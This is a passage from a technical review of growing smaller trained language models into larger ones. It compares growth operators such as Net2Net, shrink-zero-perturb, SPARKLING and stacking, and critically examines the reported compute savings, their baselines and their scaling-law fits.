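Copying does not raise the effective rank, because the extra singular values start at zero, as they did with HyperCloning. In a model grown from 14 million to 77 million parameters, Mallik and colleagues found a lower effective rank with Net2Net than with shrink-zero-perturb. Shrinking also raised the effective rank of an attention layer compared with adding noise alone, and it let the weights move further from their starting values. This suggests the network was using more of its added capacity.

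A better effective rank may not cause faster learning. Garbers and Oh measured the weights of eleven trained GPT-2-style models and found that effective rank fell in the last few layers, so a higher value is not always a sign of good training. They then built random starting weights that imitated the trained models' weight sizes and effective ranks. After 90,000 steps, these networks had validation perplexities between 21.93 and 22.24, slightly worse than the 21.68 for ordinary random weights. They ran each version only once but saw no sign of a benefit, so imitating the general shape of trained weights evidently does not replace the particular features in them.

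### Preserving the output and separating the copies

In *SPARKLING*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) agree that copying makes poor use of added width, but they keep the copies and change the training. They doubled the width of a mixture-of-experts model halfway through a training run of 200 billion tokens.

They argue that growth needs to preserve the typical size of the values inside the network, measured by the root mean square. When the width is doubled by copying, this requires halving the weights, as HyperCloning does. If the added inputs and weights are random and independent, the typical size grows only by a factor of √2, so the weights need to be divided by √2 instead. Dividing by √2 does not preserve the network's output, but random additions scaled this way reached a lower final loss than copies did. The size of the initial jump in loss again did not predict the final loss.

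The copies did worse because they received the same updates as the originals. Yu and colleagues therefore kept Adam's stored averages for the original weights and reset them to zero for the copies. This leaves the output unchanged at the moment of growth but makes the next updates differ. Resetting or copying all the averages keeps the two halves identical, and both options did worse in their tests. Yu and colleagues also raised the learning rate for the new weights alone to 1.3 times its current value over 250 steps, then let it fall. With both changes, copying went from the worst of their scaled methods to the best.

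The table compares plain copying with SPARKLING and a scratch baseline trained on the same number of tokens. The compute savings take into account the smaller model's training.

| Part doubled in width | Compute saved | Loss from scratch | Loss, plain copying | Loss, SPARKLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the experts | 20% | 2.310 | 2.328 | 2.315 |
| Residual stream | 25% | 2.280 | 2.308 | 2.293 |
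| Both | 35% | 2.223 | 2.262 | 2.242 |

SPARKLING removed at least half of the extra loss caused by plain copying, but its loss was still slightly higher than the baseline's. When Yu and colleagues instead gave both methods the same total compute, SPARKLING had the lower loss. It also had the highest average score on 12 benchmarks in all three cases. But more than half of its lead over the baseline came from one arithmetic test, so the evidence of a general improvement is weak.

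Ma and colleagues use noise instead to separate the copies. They widened a simple network from 500 to 2,000 units, and doubled the width of an image network and a GPT-2 model. All three learned faster than baselines trained from scratch and reached a lower training loss, but the image network did worse than its baseline on new images.

They also showed how to choose the noise and learning rate without testing them on the large model. For GPT-2, they tuned both while growing a model from a width of 192 to 384, then used the same settings to grow one from 1,920 to 3,840. Each tuning run took about a forty-eighth of the compute of a full-size run. The best settings stayed nearly the same across a wide range of widths. Ma and colleagues warn that the best settings for training from scratch may not suit a grown network, so tuning on a small model should include growing it too.

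μP does not require the output to stay the same. In Mallik and colleagues' tests on simple networks, it gave nearly the best possible settings for training from scratch, Net2Net and shrink-zero-perturb alike. Easier tuning is therefore a good reason to preserve the output only for someone who reuses old settings unchanged.

### Simple networks and language models

How Net2Net compares with the alternatives depends on the architecture. Mallik and colleagues tested it on simple feed-forward networks that learned an artificial mathematical function. Net2Net clearly beat training from scratch and was competitive with shrink-zero-perturb in short runs, but shrink-zero-perturb did better in longer ones. On language models, Net2Net was ahead of training from scratch early on but no longer ahead by the end of training at 20 tokens per parameter. From their fitted curves, they predict that shrink-zero-perturb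 will beat Net2Net on language models at every size and training length they considered.

Net2Net's rule preserves the smaller network's output exactly in simple networks, but often not in transformers. So Mallik and colleagues' result is good evidence against using the rule unchanged on transformers, but weaker evidence against preserving the output by other means, especially since SPARKLING worked on transformers.

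The evidence shows that a low starting loss is a poor way to choose between operators, and that new units must be able to learn different things from old ones. It is still unclear whether matching the smaller network's output exactly helps once those units can learn freely. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Mallik and colleagues compared SPARKLING with shrink-zero-perturb. The two methods also suit different developers, because shrink-zero-perturb needs only a published checkpoint, whereas SPARKLING needs the optimizer state and a run that is still in progress.

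## How much compute is saved when every cost is counted

Published savings from growth range from nothing to about 80 per cent of the training compute. Some methods save more than others, but the researchers also counted compute differently, so many of the figures need converting before we can compare them.

### Three accounts

There are three sensible ways to calculate the saving. The source-free account includes only the compute used after growth. The source-included account adds the compute used to train the source model. The elapsed-time account measures the hours until the grown model is ready.

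The table adds training times to the earlier example of growing a model from 500 million to 1 billion parameters. The times are in hours, calculated for a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch baseline | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 |
| Source model | 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 21 |
| Grown model | 1 billion | 14 billion | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 58 |

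As before, the saving is 30 per cent if the source model's training compute is left out and 5 per cent if it is included. The difference is the source's compute, which here is 25 per cent of the baseline's. A developer who grows three such models from one source can spread the source's compute over all three, and then saves about 22 per cent on each.

If the source model already exists, the grown model is ready in 58 hours, compared with 83 for training from scratch. If the developer has to train the source first, the total is 79 hours, assuming the chip works as efficiently on the small model as on the large one, which it may not. At 80 per cent of the large model's efficiency, the source would take 26 hours to train and the total would be 84, slightly longer than training from scratch.

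FLOP counts leave out the time a computer spends moving data through memory and between chips, while running times vary from one computer to another. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses "reference system time", which is the time one training step takes on a fixed reference machine multiplied by the number of steps.

In the LiGO experiments, Wang and colleagues reported savings in both FLOP and time for five methods of reusing a small model, on BERT-Base and on the image transformer DeiT-B. The saving in time was smaller than the saving in FLOP in all ten cases. For progressive stacking, the difference was less than one percentage point on BERT-Base but almost nine on DeiT-B, where the method saved 23.8 per cent of FLOP and 15.1 per cent of time. In Gong and colleagues' original stacking experiment, by contrast, the time saved (23 per cent) was larger than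 the reduction in layer computations (18 per cent).

### Which account the headline figures use

Most of the best-known figures leave out the compute used to train the smaller model. They include bert2BERT's saving of 45 per cent, LiGO's 45 per cent on the same size of BERT model, and HyperCloning's speedups of 2.2 to 4 times. Gong and colleagues' figures and SPARKLING's savings of 20 to 35 per cent cover the whole run, including training the small models.

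Bu lists Du and colleagues' stacking paper among those that leave out the compute used to train the small source model, but the paper's comparison of growth operators included it. This makes little difference for their largest model, because training the source took only about as much compute as training the full-size model on 2.5 billion tokens. Including it lowers the saving from 35.3 to 34.5 per cent.

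Mallik and colleagues did both calculations for the same runs. They grew models to 287 million parameters with shrink-zero-perturb and estimated the largest growth factor at which a grown model still beat one trained from scratch with the same compute.

| Compute (FLOP) | Largest useful growth factor, source free | Largest useful growth factor, source included |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 × 10¹⁸ | 12.4 | 8.3 |
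| 4.01 × 10¹⁸ | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 7.54 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 8.72 × 10¹⁸ | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 9.90 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 | 1.0 |

A value of 1 means that growth had no advantage at any size. The last row corresponds to 20 tokens per parameter, the usual compute-optimal point, so growth saved no compute there once the source model's training compute was counted.

We are wary of the sudden drop from 4.0 to 1.0. These runs used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the loss falls quickly at the end. If Mallik and colleagues added the source's compute to each grown model's running total, they compared a baseline near the end of its decay with grown models at an earlier point in their own decay. A grown model whose schedule ended within the same total compute might have done better.

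### Staged training

In *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022) counted the compute used to train the source model and tried to find the best time to grow it. A small model's loss falls faster per FLOP at first, then levels off while a larger model's keeps falling. Ideally, training switches to the larger model once the small model's loss no longer falls faster per FLOP.

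"Staged Training for Transformer Language Models" describes growth that is meant to preserve both the loss and the training dynamics. Preserving the training dynamics means that after growth, the loss falls as fast per FLOP as it would in a model of the same size trained from scratch to the same loss. If both are preserved, the run moves from the small model's loss curve to the large model's and then follows it.

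The growth operators used by Shen and colleagues enlarge the weights and the optimizer state, and also adjust the learning-rate schedule. The width operator doubles the width of every layer by placing two copies of each weight matrix on the diagonal of a larger one, with zeros elsewhere. The depth operator adds a new layer after each existing one, and each new layer initially passes its input through unchanged. When they reset the optimizer state to zero instead of enlarging it, training became very unstable.

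The learning-rate schedule resumes at the step where a large model trained from scratch would have the same loss as the grown model. Shen and colleagues estimated this step as a fixed fraction of the number of steps the smaller source model had taken. The compute figures below are calculated from parameter counts, excluding embeddings.

| Growth | Cost of one source step, in large-model steps | Value of one source step, in large-model steps |
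|---|---|---|
| Double the depth | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Double the width | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Double both | 0.125 | 0.40 |

For example, 5,000 steps at half depth use as much compute as 2,500 at full depth but make as much progress as 3,500. This saves the equivalent of 1,000 full-depth steps, which is 10 per cent of a 10,000-step run but only 7 per cent of a 14,000-step run.

The developer grows the model when the slope of the loss curve, measured as the improvement in loss per unit of extra compute, falls to a set threshold. Growing earlier gives up progress the smaller model could have made with little compute, while growing later spends compute on a model that has nearly stopped improving. Shen and colleagues derived from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws that the thresholds and exchange rates do not depend on model size, so a developer can measure them once on small models and reuse them on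 large ones.

Tests of the method used GPT-2 models trained on C4, a public collection of web text. The table shows the compute saved for a 760-million-parameter model, compared with baselines stopped at three different points.

| Growth | Baseline of 5,000 steps | Baseline of 10,000 steps | Baseline of 14,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the width once | 22.5% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| Double the depth once | 37.0% | 11.0% | 6.1% |
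| Double the depth twice | 30.0% | 14.5% | 10.4% |

Shen and colleagues relied on Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws and so considered about 10,000 steps compute-optimal. That is 5.2 billion tokens, or about 7 per parameter. Their 14,000-step baseline had about 10 tokens per parameter, half the figure now in general use, and the savings were still falling. The savings held up better on a model of 125 million parameters, where doubling the depth once still saved 20 per cent at about 46 tokens per parameter.

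They also used the scaling laws to calculate how much compute a perfect growth operator could save. Compared with the most efficient single model trained from scratch, two stages would save 17 per cent, three would save 21 per cent and ten would save 24 per cent, whatever the target loss. The 37 per cent in the table exceeds these limits because the baseline was too large for its training length, and a smaller model trained from scratch could have reached the same loss with less compute.

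### Starting with no layers at all

Bu reports much larger savings with the compute for training the source model included. His largest run grew a GPT-2-style model to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters. The source model had only the embedding, a normalization layer and the output table, with no transformer blocks, and about 150 million parameters. He trained it for 480,000 steps, added 60 randomly initialized blocks, and trained the full model for the remaining 120,000 steps. The final validation loss was within 0.2 per cent of the loss of a baseline trained at full size for all 600,000 steps.

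If growth comes after a share p of the steps, Bu's cost formula gives

compute ÷ baseline compute = p × N(small) ÷ N(large) + (1 − p)

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the run uses 0.8 × 0.15 ÷ 7 + 0.2, or about 0.22, of the compute needed to train at full size throughout, a saving of 78 per cent. Starting from a source with one block, which has 270 million parameters, saves 77 per cent. The last fifth of the run trains the full-size model, so growing at this point cannot save more than 80 per cent.

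Bu's formula gives a compute saving of 55 per cent, or a speedup of 2.2 times, for his smaller example, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters. This is much less than the roughly fivefold speedup he describes across model sizes, because the source model, which has no layers, still has 39 million parameters, almost a third of the total. The final loss was within 0.5 per cent of the baseline's.

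He also trained Llama-3-style models with 0.25 to 2 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3-style mixture-of-experts models that used 0.2 to 0.5 billion parameters per token. He reports that growth made training 3 to 5 times as efficient, and that the advantage increased with model size. Some increase is inevitable, because a model without blocks uses a smaller fraction of the full model's compute as the full model gets bigger.

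### Mixing

Bu's explanation relies on what he calls mixing. Just after growth, the grown model's loss jumps well above the baseline's. It then falls quickly until it nearly matches the baseline's loss at the same step, and the two curves continue together. The mixing time is the amount of training between growth and that point.

With a constant learning rate, the mixing time barely depended on when the model grew. A 12-layer model needed about 16 billion tokens to catch up, whether it grew after 10 or 60 per cent of the run. Quadrupling the batch size after growth reduced the number of steps but gave a similar final loss, so the mixing time seems to depend on the amount of data. Under a cosine schedule, language models that grew after about half the run no longer caught up, because the learning rate had already fallen too far.

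This suggests growing one trial model very early, training a baseline alongside it, and stopping both when their losses meet. In the main run, the developer should then grow the model at least one mixing time before the learning rate starts to decay.

Bu compared 150 combinations of source size, final size and growth time, for final models of up to 1 billion parameters. Source models with zero or one block gave nearly the best loss for any amount of compute. One-block and six-block sources worked about equally well when the model was grown 60 per cent of the way through the run, but the six-block source took more compute. Growing in two stages gave no further benefit, though it often did in Shen and colleagues' tests.

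### How far to trust the 80 per cent

The small loss gap matters less than one might expect at 7 billion parameters. A loss curve is nearly flat late in training, so a tiny difference in loss can correspond to a lot of compute. Mallik and colleagues fitted a curve to their own scratch baselines:

loss = 1.395 + 18,807 ÷ N^0.629 + 96 ÷ D^0.267

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. By the batch size and text length in Bu's settings, his largest model trained on about 39 billion tokens. On this curve, a baseline could finish 0.2 per cent higher with about 8 per cent fewer tokens, which would reduce the saving from 78 to 76 per cent. For the 124-million-parameter model, assuming Bu's usual batch size, a gap of 0.5 per cent is worth about 30 per cent of the tokens. The saving would then fall from 55 to about 36 per cent. These are rough conversions, since the curve comes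 from different data and from models of at most 1.2 billion parameters.

The choice of baseline is a bigger concern. At 39 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model had seen fewer than 6 tokens per parameter, so it was much larger than compute-optimal. As in Shen and colleagues' shortest runs, a smaller model trained from scratch might have performed nearly as well with far less compute. The Llama-style runs avoid this problem because they used 50 tokens per parameter.

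Late growth may look better in Bu's language-model experiments than it would in practice, because the models all trained on a small, repeated dataset. That dataset, OpenWebText, is a collection of web pages containing about 9 billion tokens. A 2-billion-parameter model at 50 tokens per parameter trains on 100 billion tokens, or about 11 times the size of the collection. If it grows at 80 per cent of the run, it still has 20 billion tokens left, enough to cover the text twice. Even the 7-billion-parameter model trained on almost 8 billion tokens after growth. In an ordinary run on fresh text, the new blocks would never train on the first 80 per cent of the data.

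It is also unclear what a model with no blocks can pass on to a larger one. It has no attention, so it predicts the next token from only the current token and its position. It can learn which words tend to follow which and give the embedding and output tables useful values. In the largest run, these tables hold about 2 per cent of the final weights, and the other 98 per cent start at random values. The blocks must then learn in a fifth of the run nearly everything the baseline's blocks learn in the whole run.

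Trained tables could help a good deal, because the entries for rare words take a long time to learn. Bu's control run supports this. A baseline trained from scratch for only the steps after growth did clearly worse than the progressive run. At 7 billion parameters, this baseline uses 92 per cent of the compute of the whole progressive run, so the test is close to an equal-compute one. At 124 million parameters it uses only 44 per cent, so the comparison is much weaker evidence.

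Bu's convergence theory does not explain the result. His formula predicts a large final loss gap here, but the measured gap was tiny. The predicted gap is large because about 84 per cent of the summed learning rate falls before growth, and because the lowest loss a model can reach must be far higher when it is given only one token than when it is given the whole passage.

Mixing also conflicts with Shen and colleagues' results, in which a source step was worth 0.70 of a full-size step when depth doubled and only 0.40 when depth and width both doubled. If Bu's curves meet, a step of a model with no blocks is eventually worth almost as much as a step of a model with 60. Both findings can be true only if a grown model learns faster than a model trained from scratch with the same loss. Bu claims this, but Shen and colleagues did not observe it.

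We know of no independent replication. Because of the control run, we think part of the saving is real, but we would not count on 80 per cent without a test on a model with several billion parameters, trained on at least 20 fresh tokens per parameter.

### Stacking against a fully decayed baseline

The best-known sceptical result, published in 2023 by Kaddour and colleagues, predates Bu's work. They argued that many reported speedups came from an unfair comparison. Suppose a stacked model and a baseline both train for 400,000 steps and finish with the same loss, but the stacked model finishes sooner. This doesn't prove a speedup, because the baseline's learning-rate schedule was set for the longer time. A baseline scheduled to end when the stacked model did might have reached the same loss. They found this flaw in several papers, including Gong and colleagues' on progressive stacking.

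They gave every method the same budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours of reference system time and decayed the learning rate fully within that budget. They tested stacking on a 120-million-parameter BERT model and on T5-Base, a transformer that reads one text and writes another. Each score is an average over three runs. GLUE is the collection of language tests used earlier for BERT, and SNI tests whether a model can follow written instructions.

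| Model and test | Training | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, GLUE | Baseline | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| BERT, GLUE | Stacking | 76.8 | 78.4 | 79.4 |
| T5, SNI | Baseline | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| T5, SNI | Stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |

On T5, stacking did as well in 6 hours as the baseline did in 12, but it had no advantage by 24 hours. Its training loss was lower than the baseline's at every budget, though only slightly at 24 hours. Kaddour and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tested improved on the baseline's test scores at the longest budget.

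The BERT scores fit that conclusion less well, since stacking's lead on GLUE grew with the budget. The lead was 1.1 points at 24 hours, but the baseline's scores varied by about as much between runs, so this could be chance. On SuperGLUE, a harder collection of tests, stacking and the baseline were level. All the runs used a single graphics card, and Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for much longer training.

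Later work has only partly answered them. Du and colleagues found large gains from stacking at 7 billion parameters, but neither their grown model nor their baseline had finished its learning-rate decay. In Bu's runs, the learning rate did decay to zero, and his shorter control run is the kind of baseline Kaddour and colleagues asked for. Yu and colleagues found that SPARKLING reached a lower loss than a baseline trained from scratch with the same total compute. So growth can beat a properly scheduled baseline, but there is much less evidence for this than the number of published speedups suggests.

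### Savings compared

The table converts speedups into the share saved. A dash means no figure is available. The two elapsed times from Wang and colleagues exclude the time spent training the source model.

| Method and test | Grown model | Source free | Source included | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bert2BERT, Wang and colleagues | BERT, 110 million | 29% | – | 25% |
| LiGO, Wang and colleagues | BERT, 110 million | 45% | About 33% | 41% |
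| Progressive stacking, Gong and colleagues | BERT, 110 million | – | 18% | 23% |
| Progressive stacking, Kaddour and colleagues | BERT, 120 million, and T5-Base | – | – | No clear gain at 24 hours |
| Staged training, Shen and colleagues | GPT-2, 760 million | – | 5–15% at 10,000 steps | – |
| Shrink-zero-perturb, Mallik and colleagues | GPT-2 style, 287 million | Some, up to 4.6-fold growth | None at 20 tokens per parameter | – |
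| HyperCloning, Samragh and colleagues | 1.3 to 2.9 billion | 55–75% | Negative for OLMo, at about four times the baseline's compute | – |
| SPARKLING, Yu and colleagues | Mixture of experts | – | 20–35%, with slightly higher loss | – |
| Stacking, Du and colleagues | Llama style, 7 billion | 35% | 34–35% | – |
| No-layer start, Bu | GPT-2 style, 124 million | – | 55%, with loss up to 0.5% higher | – |
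| No-layer start, Bu | GPT-2 style, 7 billion | – | 78%, with loss up to 0.2% higher | – |

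## How far and for how long growth helps

Each saving in the comparison above comes from a single growth factor, training length and source model. Mallik and colleagues systematically varied how much the model grows and how long it trains afterwards, and Liew and Kato did the same for how long the source model trained beforehand. Both teams found that the advantage over training from scratch eventually disappears. Their results are hard to reconcile with those of Bu, who reports that the advantage increases with model size.

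### How much larger than the source

Mallik and colleagues trained language models that had 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters and differed only in width, using 10, 20 or 30 tokens per parameter. To find how far growth helps, they fixed the final model size, then trained one model of that size from scratch and several grown from smaller trained models of different sizes. They then compared the validation losses of these runs at the same amount of compute.

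Plotted against the growth factor, with the scratch baseline at 1, these losses first fall and then rise. Mallik and colleagues fitted a parabola to them, using the logarithm of the growth factor g:

loss ≈ a × (ln g − ln g(best))² + c

The lowest point of the parabola gives the best growth factor. A horizontal line drawn from the baseline's loss meets the parabola again further to the right, at a value called the upper growth factor, which is the largest useful growth factor given earlier.

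The two factors are closely linked because a parabola is symmetrical. If it passes through the baseline's loss at ln g = 0, it returns to that loss at 2 × ln g(best), so the upper factor is the square of the best one. For a 134-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter, the best factor was 2.11, whose square is 4.45, and the reported upper factor was 4.49. The upper factor therefore adds little independent evidence, and any error in the best factor carries over to it.

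Mallik and colleagues estimated that error by refitting the parabola to 1,000 random resamples of the grown models. The table gives the averages and standard deviations at the end of training, with 20 tokens per parameter. It excludes the source model's compute.

| Grown model | Operator | Best factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 134 million | Shrink-zero-perturb | 2.1 ± 0.1 | 4.5 ± 0.2 |
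| Language model, 134 million | Net2Net | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language model, 287 million | Shrink-zero-perturb | 2.0 ± 0.6 | 4.2 ± 2.2 |
| Language model, 287 million | Net2Net | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Simple network, width 384 | Shrink-zero-perturb | 2.4 ± 0.2 | 6.6 ± 1.0 |
| Simple network, width 384 | Net2Net | 2.3 ± 0.1 | 6.2 ± 0.7 |

The estimated limit for the 287-million-parameter model has an error of 2.2, so the true limit could easily be a growth factor of 2 or 6. This uncertainty supports their advice to double the model if there is only enough compute for one run. Doubling is close to the best factor in most of these tests and usually well below the limit. They acknowledge that they tested too few small growth factors to locate the best one reliably.

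The figures also depend on which parameters one counts. Mallik and colleagues include the embedding and a separate output table, which together hold about 45 per cent of the weights in the 287-million-parameter model and almost 90 per cent in the smallest one. Growing from 77 to 287 million parameters is a factor of 3.7 by their count, but the blocks grow by a factor of 6.25 because the width rises from 512 to 1,280. Counting only the blocks, as Liew and Kato do, would raise an upper growth factor of 4.6 for the larger model to between 8 and 9.

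Mallik and colleagues see a similar limit in the data from *Stacking Your Transformers*, where Du and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve but reported only the best growth factor. If those curves are also symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, best factors of 2 to 4 imply an upper limit between 4 and 16. LiGO's saving when growing BERT-Small 16-fold into BERT-Large also suggests that the limit can be high.

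As the growth factor rises, the source model supplies a smaller share of the weights. Mallik and colleagues found that at high growth factors, measures such as effective rank increasingly resembled those of a baseline trained from scratch. This dilution would explain an advantage that shrinks to zero. For the grown model to end up worse than the baseline, the inherited weights must also do some harm. Mallik and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these weights keep the network in a poor region of the loss landscape.

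### How long the grown model trains

The upper growth factor falls as training continues, as the earlier figures for the 287-million-parameter model showed. With Net2Net, it fell from 7.6 after about 3 tokens per parameter to 1 after 20.

To see the effect across sizes, Mallik and colleagues took the runs with a growth factor of about 2 and fitted one loss formula to the grown models and another to the scratch baselines. The baseline's formula is the one used earlier to convert Bu's loss gaps into tokens. With N for parameters and D for the tokens seen after growth, the two are

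from scratch: loss = 1.395 + 18,807 ÷ N^0.629 + 96 ÷ D^0.267

shrink-zero-perturb: loss = 1.278 + 1,038 ÷ N^0.439 + 68 ÷ D^0.257

Each formula predicts loss from model size and training length. The table gives the baseline's predicted loss minus the grown model's, so a positive number means that growth is ahead and zero means that the two methods do equally well. The values in the last column are extrapolated beyond the runs.

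| Grown model | 10 tokens per parameter | 20 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.006 | −0.005 |
| 287 million | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.067 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.055 |

A trained source gives the grown model a head start in learning from data, but the advantage fades because the baseline later learns the same things and each further token helps both models less. In the formulas, the last term is smaller for the grown model, but the difference narrows as D rises. Mallik and colleagues conclude that growth is worth considering mainly at or below 20 tokens per parameter.

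The printed coefficients support a weaker conclusion. At 100 million parameters, training from scratch catches up with growth at about 50 tokens per parameter. Above roughly 250 million parameters, growth's advantage shrinks with longer training, but training from scratch doesn't catch up at any realistic training length.

However, the predictions for larger models depend on a doubtful difference between the fits. The first number in each formula is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It should be nearly equal for the two kinds of model, which have the same architecture and train on the same text, but it is 0.117 lower for the grown models. The difference probably comes from fitting five coefficients to a narrow range of sizes. There were only two runs at 1.2 billion parameters, and it would be unwise to rely on the formulas far above that size, whichever method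 they favour.

Stacking has kept its advantage through much longer training. Du and colleagues trained a stacked 410-million-parameter model on about 1,800 tokens per parameter, and its speedup was still 31 per cent near the end. They fitted a logarithmic curve to the improvement in loss and predict that the improvement would remain substantial beyond 8 trillion tokens. The unfinished learning-rate decay is again a reason for caution, but if the result is right, 20 tokens per parameter cannot be a general limit for growth in depth.

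### How long the source trained

Liew and Kato asked whether a source can be too well trained. In more than 450 runs with base models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, they studied two ways of reusing a model. One was growth, and the other was continual pretraining, in which a model of unchanged size trains on a new kind of text. For growth, they mostly doubled the number of parameters in the blocks, by stacking or by widening. The final loss followed this law:

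L = A × D1^(−α1) × D2^(−α2 + α3 × ln D1) + E

- L is the grown model's loss on text it has not seen.
- D1 is the number of tokens the source trained on.
- D2 is the number of tokens the grown model then trains on.
- E is the loss that would remain however long training lasted.
- A sets the overall scale of the part that training can remove.
- α1 measures how much a longer-trained source lowers the loss.
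- α2 measures how quickly training after growth lowers it.
- α3 measures how much a longer-trained source slows that later improvement.

The last of these, α3, makes the law unusual. If it were zero, a longer-trained source would lower the whole loss curve without changing the rate of improvement. Including it cut the typical error in predicting a held-out run from 0.0078 to 0.0028 for stacking, and from 0.0048 to 0.0028 for widening. The effect persisted when the stacked checkpoint came from the constant phase of the learning-rate schedule, so raising a decayed learning rate again cannot be the whole cause.

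Liew and Kato also fitted the law to stacked models of several sizes at once, with an extra term for model size. They obtained α1 = 0.087, α2 = 0.119 and α3 = 0.003. The exponent on D2 then depends on the source as follows:

source trained on 10 billion tokens: 0.119 − 0.003 × 23.0 = 0.050

source trained on 1 trillion tokens: 0.119 − 0.003 × 27.6 = 0.036

Ten times more training after growth lowers the part of the loss that depends on tokens by 11 per cent with the first source and by 8 per cent with the second. The second source starts well ahead, though, and its lead takes a long time to disappear:

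| Tokens after growth | Token-dependent loss with the 1-trillion-token source, relative to the 10-billion-token source |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 11% lower |
| 10 billion | 8% lower |
| 100 billion | 5% lower |
| 1 trillion | 2% lower |
| 10 trillion | 1% higher |

The crossover comes at the same D2 for any two sources. Because D2^(α3 × ln D1) equals D1^(α3 × ln D2), the total exponent of D1 in the law is −α1 + α3 × ln D2. This exponent reaches zero when D2 is e^(α1 ÷ α3), or about 4 trillion tokens. Beyond that, a longer-trained source gives a higher loss.

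The 4 trillion figure is extremely uncertain because the published α3 has only one significant digit. An α3 of 0.0035 would put the crossover at 60 billion tokens, and one of 0.0025 would put it above 1,000 trillion.

The measured losses show the convergence more reliably. Liew and Kato stacked a source of 0.5 billion parameters to 1 billion and trained the result for an unusually long time:

| Tokens after growth | Loss, source trained on 9 billion tokens | Loss, source trained on 74 billion tokens | Difference |
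|---|---|---|---|
| 148 billion | 2.1997 | 2.1913 | 0.0083 |
| 185 billion | 2.1823 | 2.1764 | 0.0060 |
| 221 billion | 2.1780 | 2.1728 | 0.0052 |
| 258 billion | 2.1659 | 2.1616 | 0.0043 |

The better source's lead had halved by the end. Each loss has an estimated error of 0.0012 to 0.0016, so the remaining difference is only about twice its own error.

Training the source on the extra 65 billion tokens took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and in the end lowered the loss by 0.004. The same compute spent on the grown model would have lowered it by about 0.01, judging by its average progress over the table. A developer who trains a source only to enlarge it should therefore stop early. Someone who already has a finished model loses nothing by using it, and switching to an earlier checkpoint would not help before the crossover.

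### When training from scratch overtakes

A model trained from scratch starts far behind a stacked model but improves faster. In Liew and Kato's fit for models trained from scratch, the exponent on tokens is 0.092, about twice the value for a stacked model. In their comparison of 1-billion-parameter models, every stacked model was ahead at first, but training from scratch eventually overtook them. Training the source model for longer delays the crossover because it lowers the stacked model's loss at every point before then, but each additional token of source training adds less delay.

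They also calculated the break-even point when the source and the grown model train on the same number of tokens. Doubling a 100-billion-parameter source would stop helping at 13 trillion tokens. At that point, a baseline trained from scratch on 13 trillion tokens would do as well as the grown model, even though the grown model also had the benefit of the source's 13 trillion. The break-even point comes earlier for larger models.

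This is a hundredfold extrapolation in model size, and it relies on unreliable coefficients. For the stacked 1-billion-parameter model, the printed coefficients predict losses about 0.2 below those in the table above. That gap is much larger than the differences that determine whether growth or training from scratch is better.

The predicted crossover between sources is also unconfirmed. Liew and Kato looked for it by doubling a 15-million-parameter model and training the result on up to 27.7 billion tokens. One source had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and another on about 630. After 9.2 billion tokens, the lightly trained source gave the lower loss, 3.070 against 3.074, a possible sign of a crossover. By the end, its loss was 3.056 against 3.054 for the other, with an estimated error of 0.006. They concluded that random variation was too large to tell what happens after the loss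 curves meet.

It is also unclear why longer training makes a source harder to improve, and gradient size is at best a partial explanation. During continual pretraining on code, gradients were larger when the source had trained for longer, and the paper suggests that such a source sits in a steep region where optimization is difficult. For stacking, however, a figure caption reports larger gradients while the accompanying text reports smaller ones. Neither the size of the weights nor the variability of the loss was clearly related to how long the source had trained.

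Liew and Kato also built a toy model that reproduces the logarithmic slowdown. In it, a network learns features arranged in a branching tree, with rarer features further from the root. The slowdown follows from the assumption that training the source network makes the tree branch more widely. They chose this assumption to produce the slowdown, so the model shows that such a slowdown is possible but doesn't explain why it would occur in real networks.

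### How overtrained published models are

Anyone growing a public model will probably start far outside the range of these experiments. The table uses the training lengths that Google, Hugging Face and Alibaba reported for three open models released in 2025.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 27 billion | 14 trillion | About 520 |
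| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | About 3,700 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | About 4,400 |

In Liew and Kato's long runs, the 0.5-billion-parameter source was trained on at most about 140 tokens per parameter. Their law gives an exponent of about 0.029 for a source trained as long as SmolLM3 and 0.045 for one of the same size trained on the compute-optimal 60 billion tokens. Further training would be roughly two-thirds as effective for the longer-trained source. The direction of this estimate is more trustworthy than its magnitude, because it extends the law to 150 times more source training than those runs had.

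If the developer also wants to overtrain the grown model, that model will need thousands of tokens per parameter after growth. Most of the evidence that growth gives a lasting advantage comes from much shorter training.

### Why Bu's gains rise with scale

The timing of growth explains part of the conflict between these limits and the rising gains that Bu reports. His Llama-3-style models trained on 50 tokens per parameter and his DeepSeek-V3-style models on 100, but they grew after 80 per cent of the run. That left 10 tokens per parameter after growth for the Llama-style models, 20 for the DeepSeek-style ones and little more than 1 for the largest GPT-2-style model, all within the range where Mallik and colleagues also found growth useful. When Bu grew models early, their losses only matched the baseline's, so a run that grows after 10 per cent of its steps saves at most about 10 per cent.

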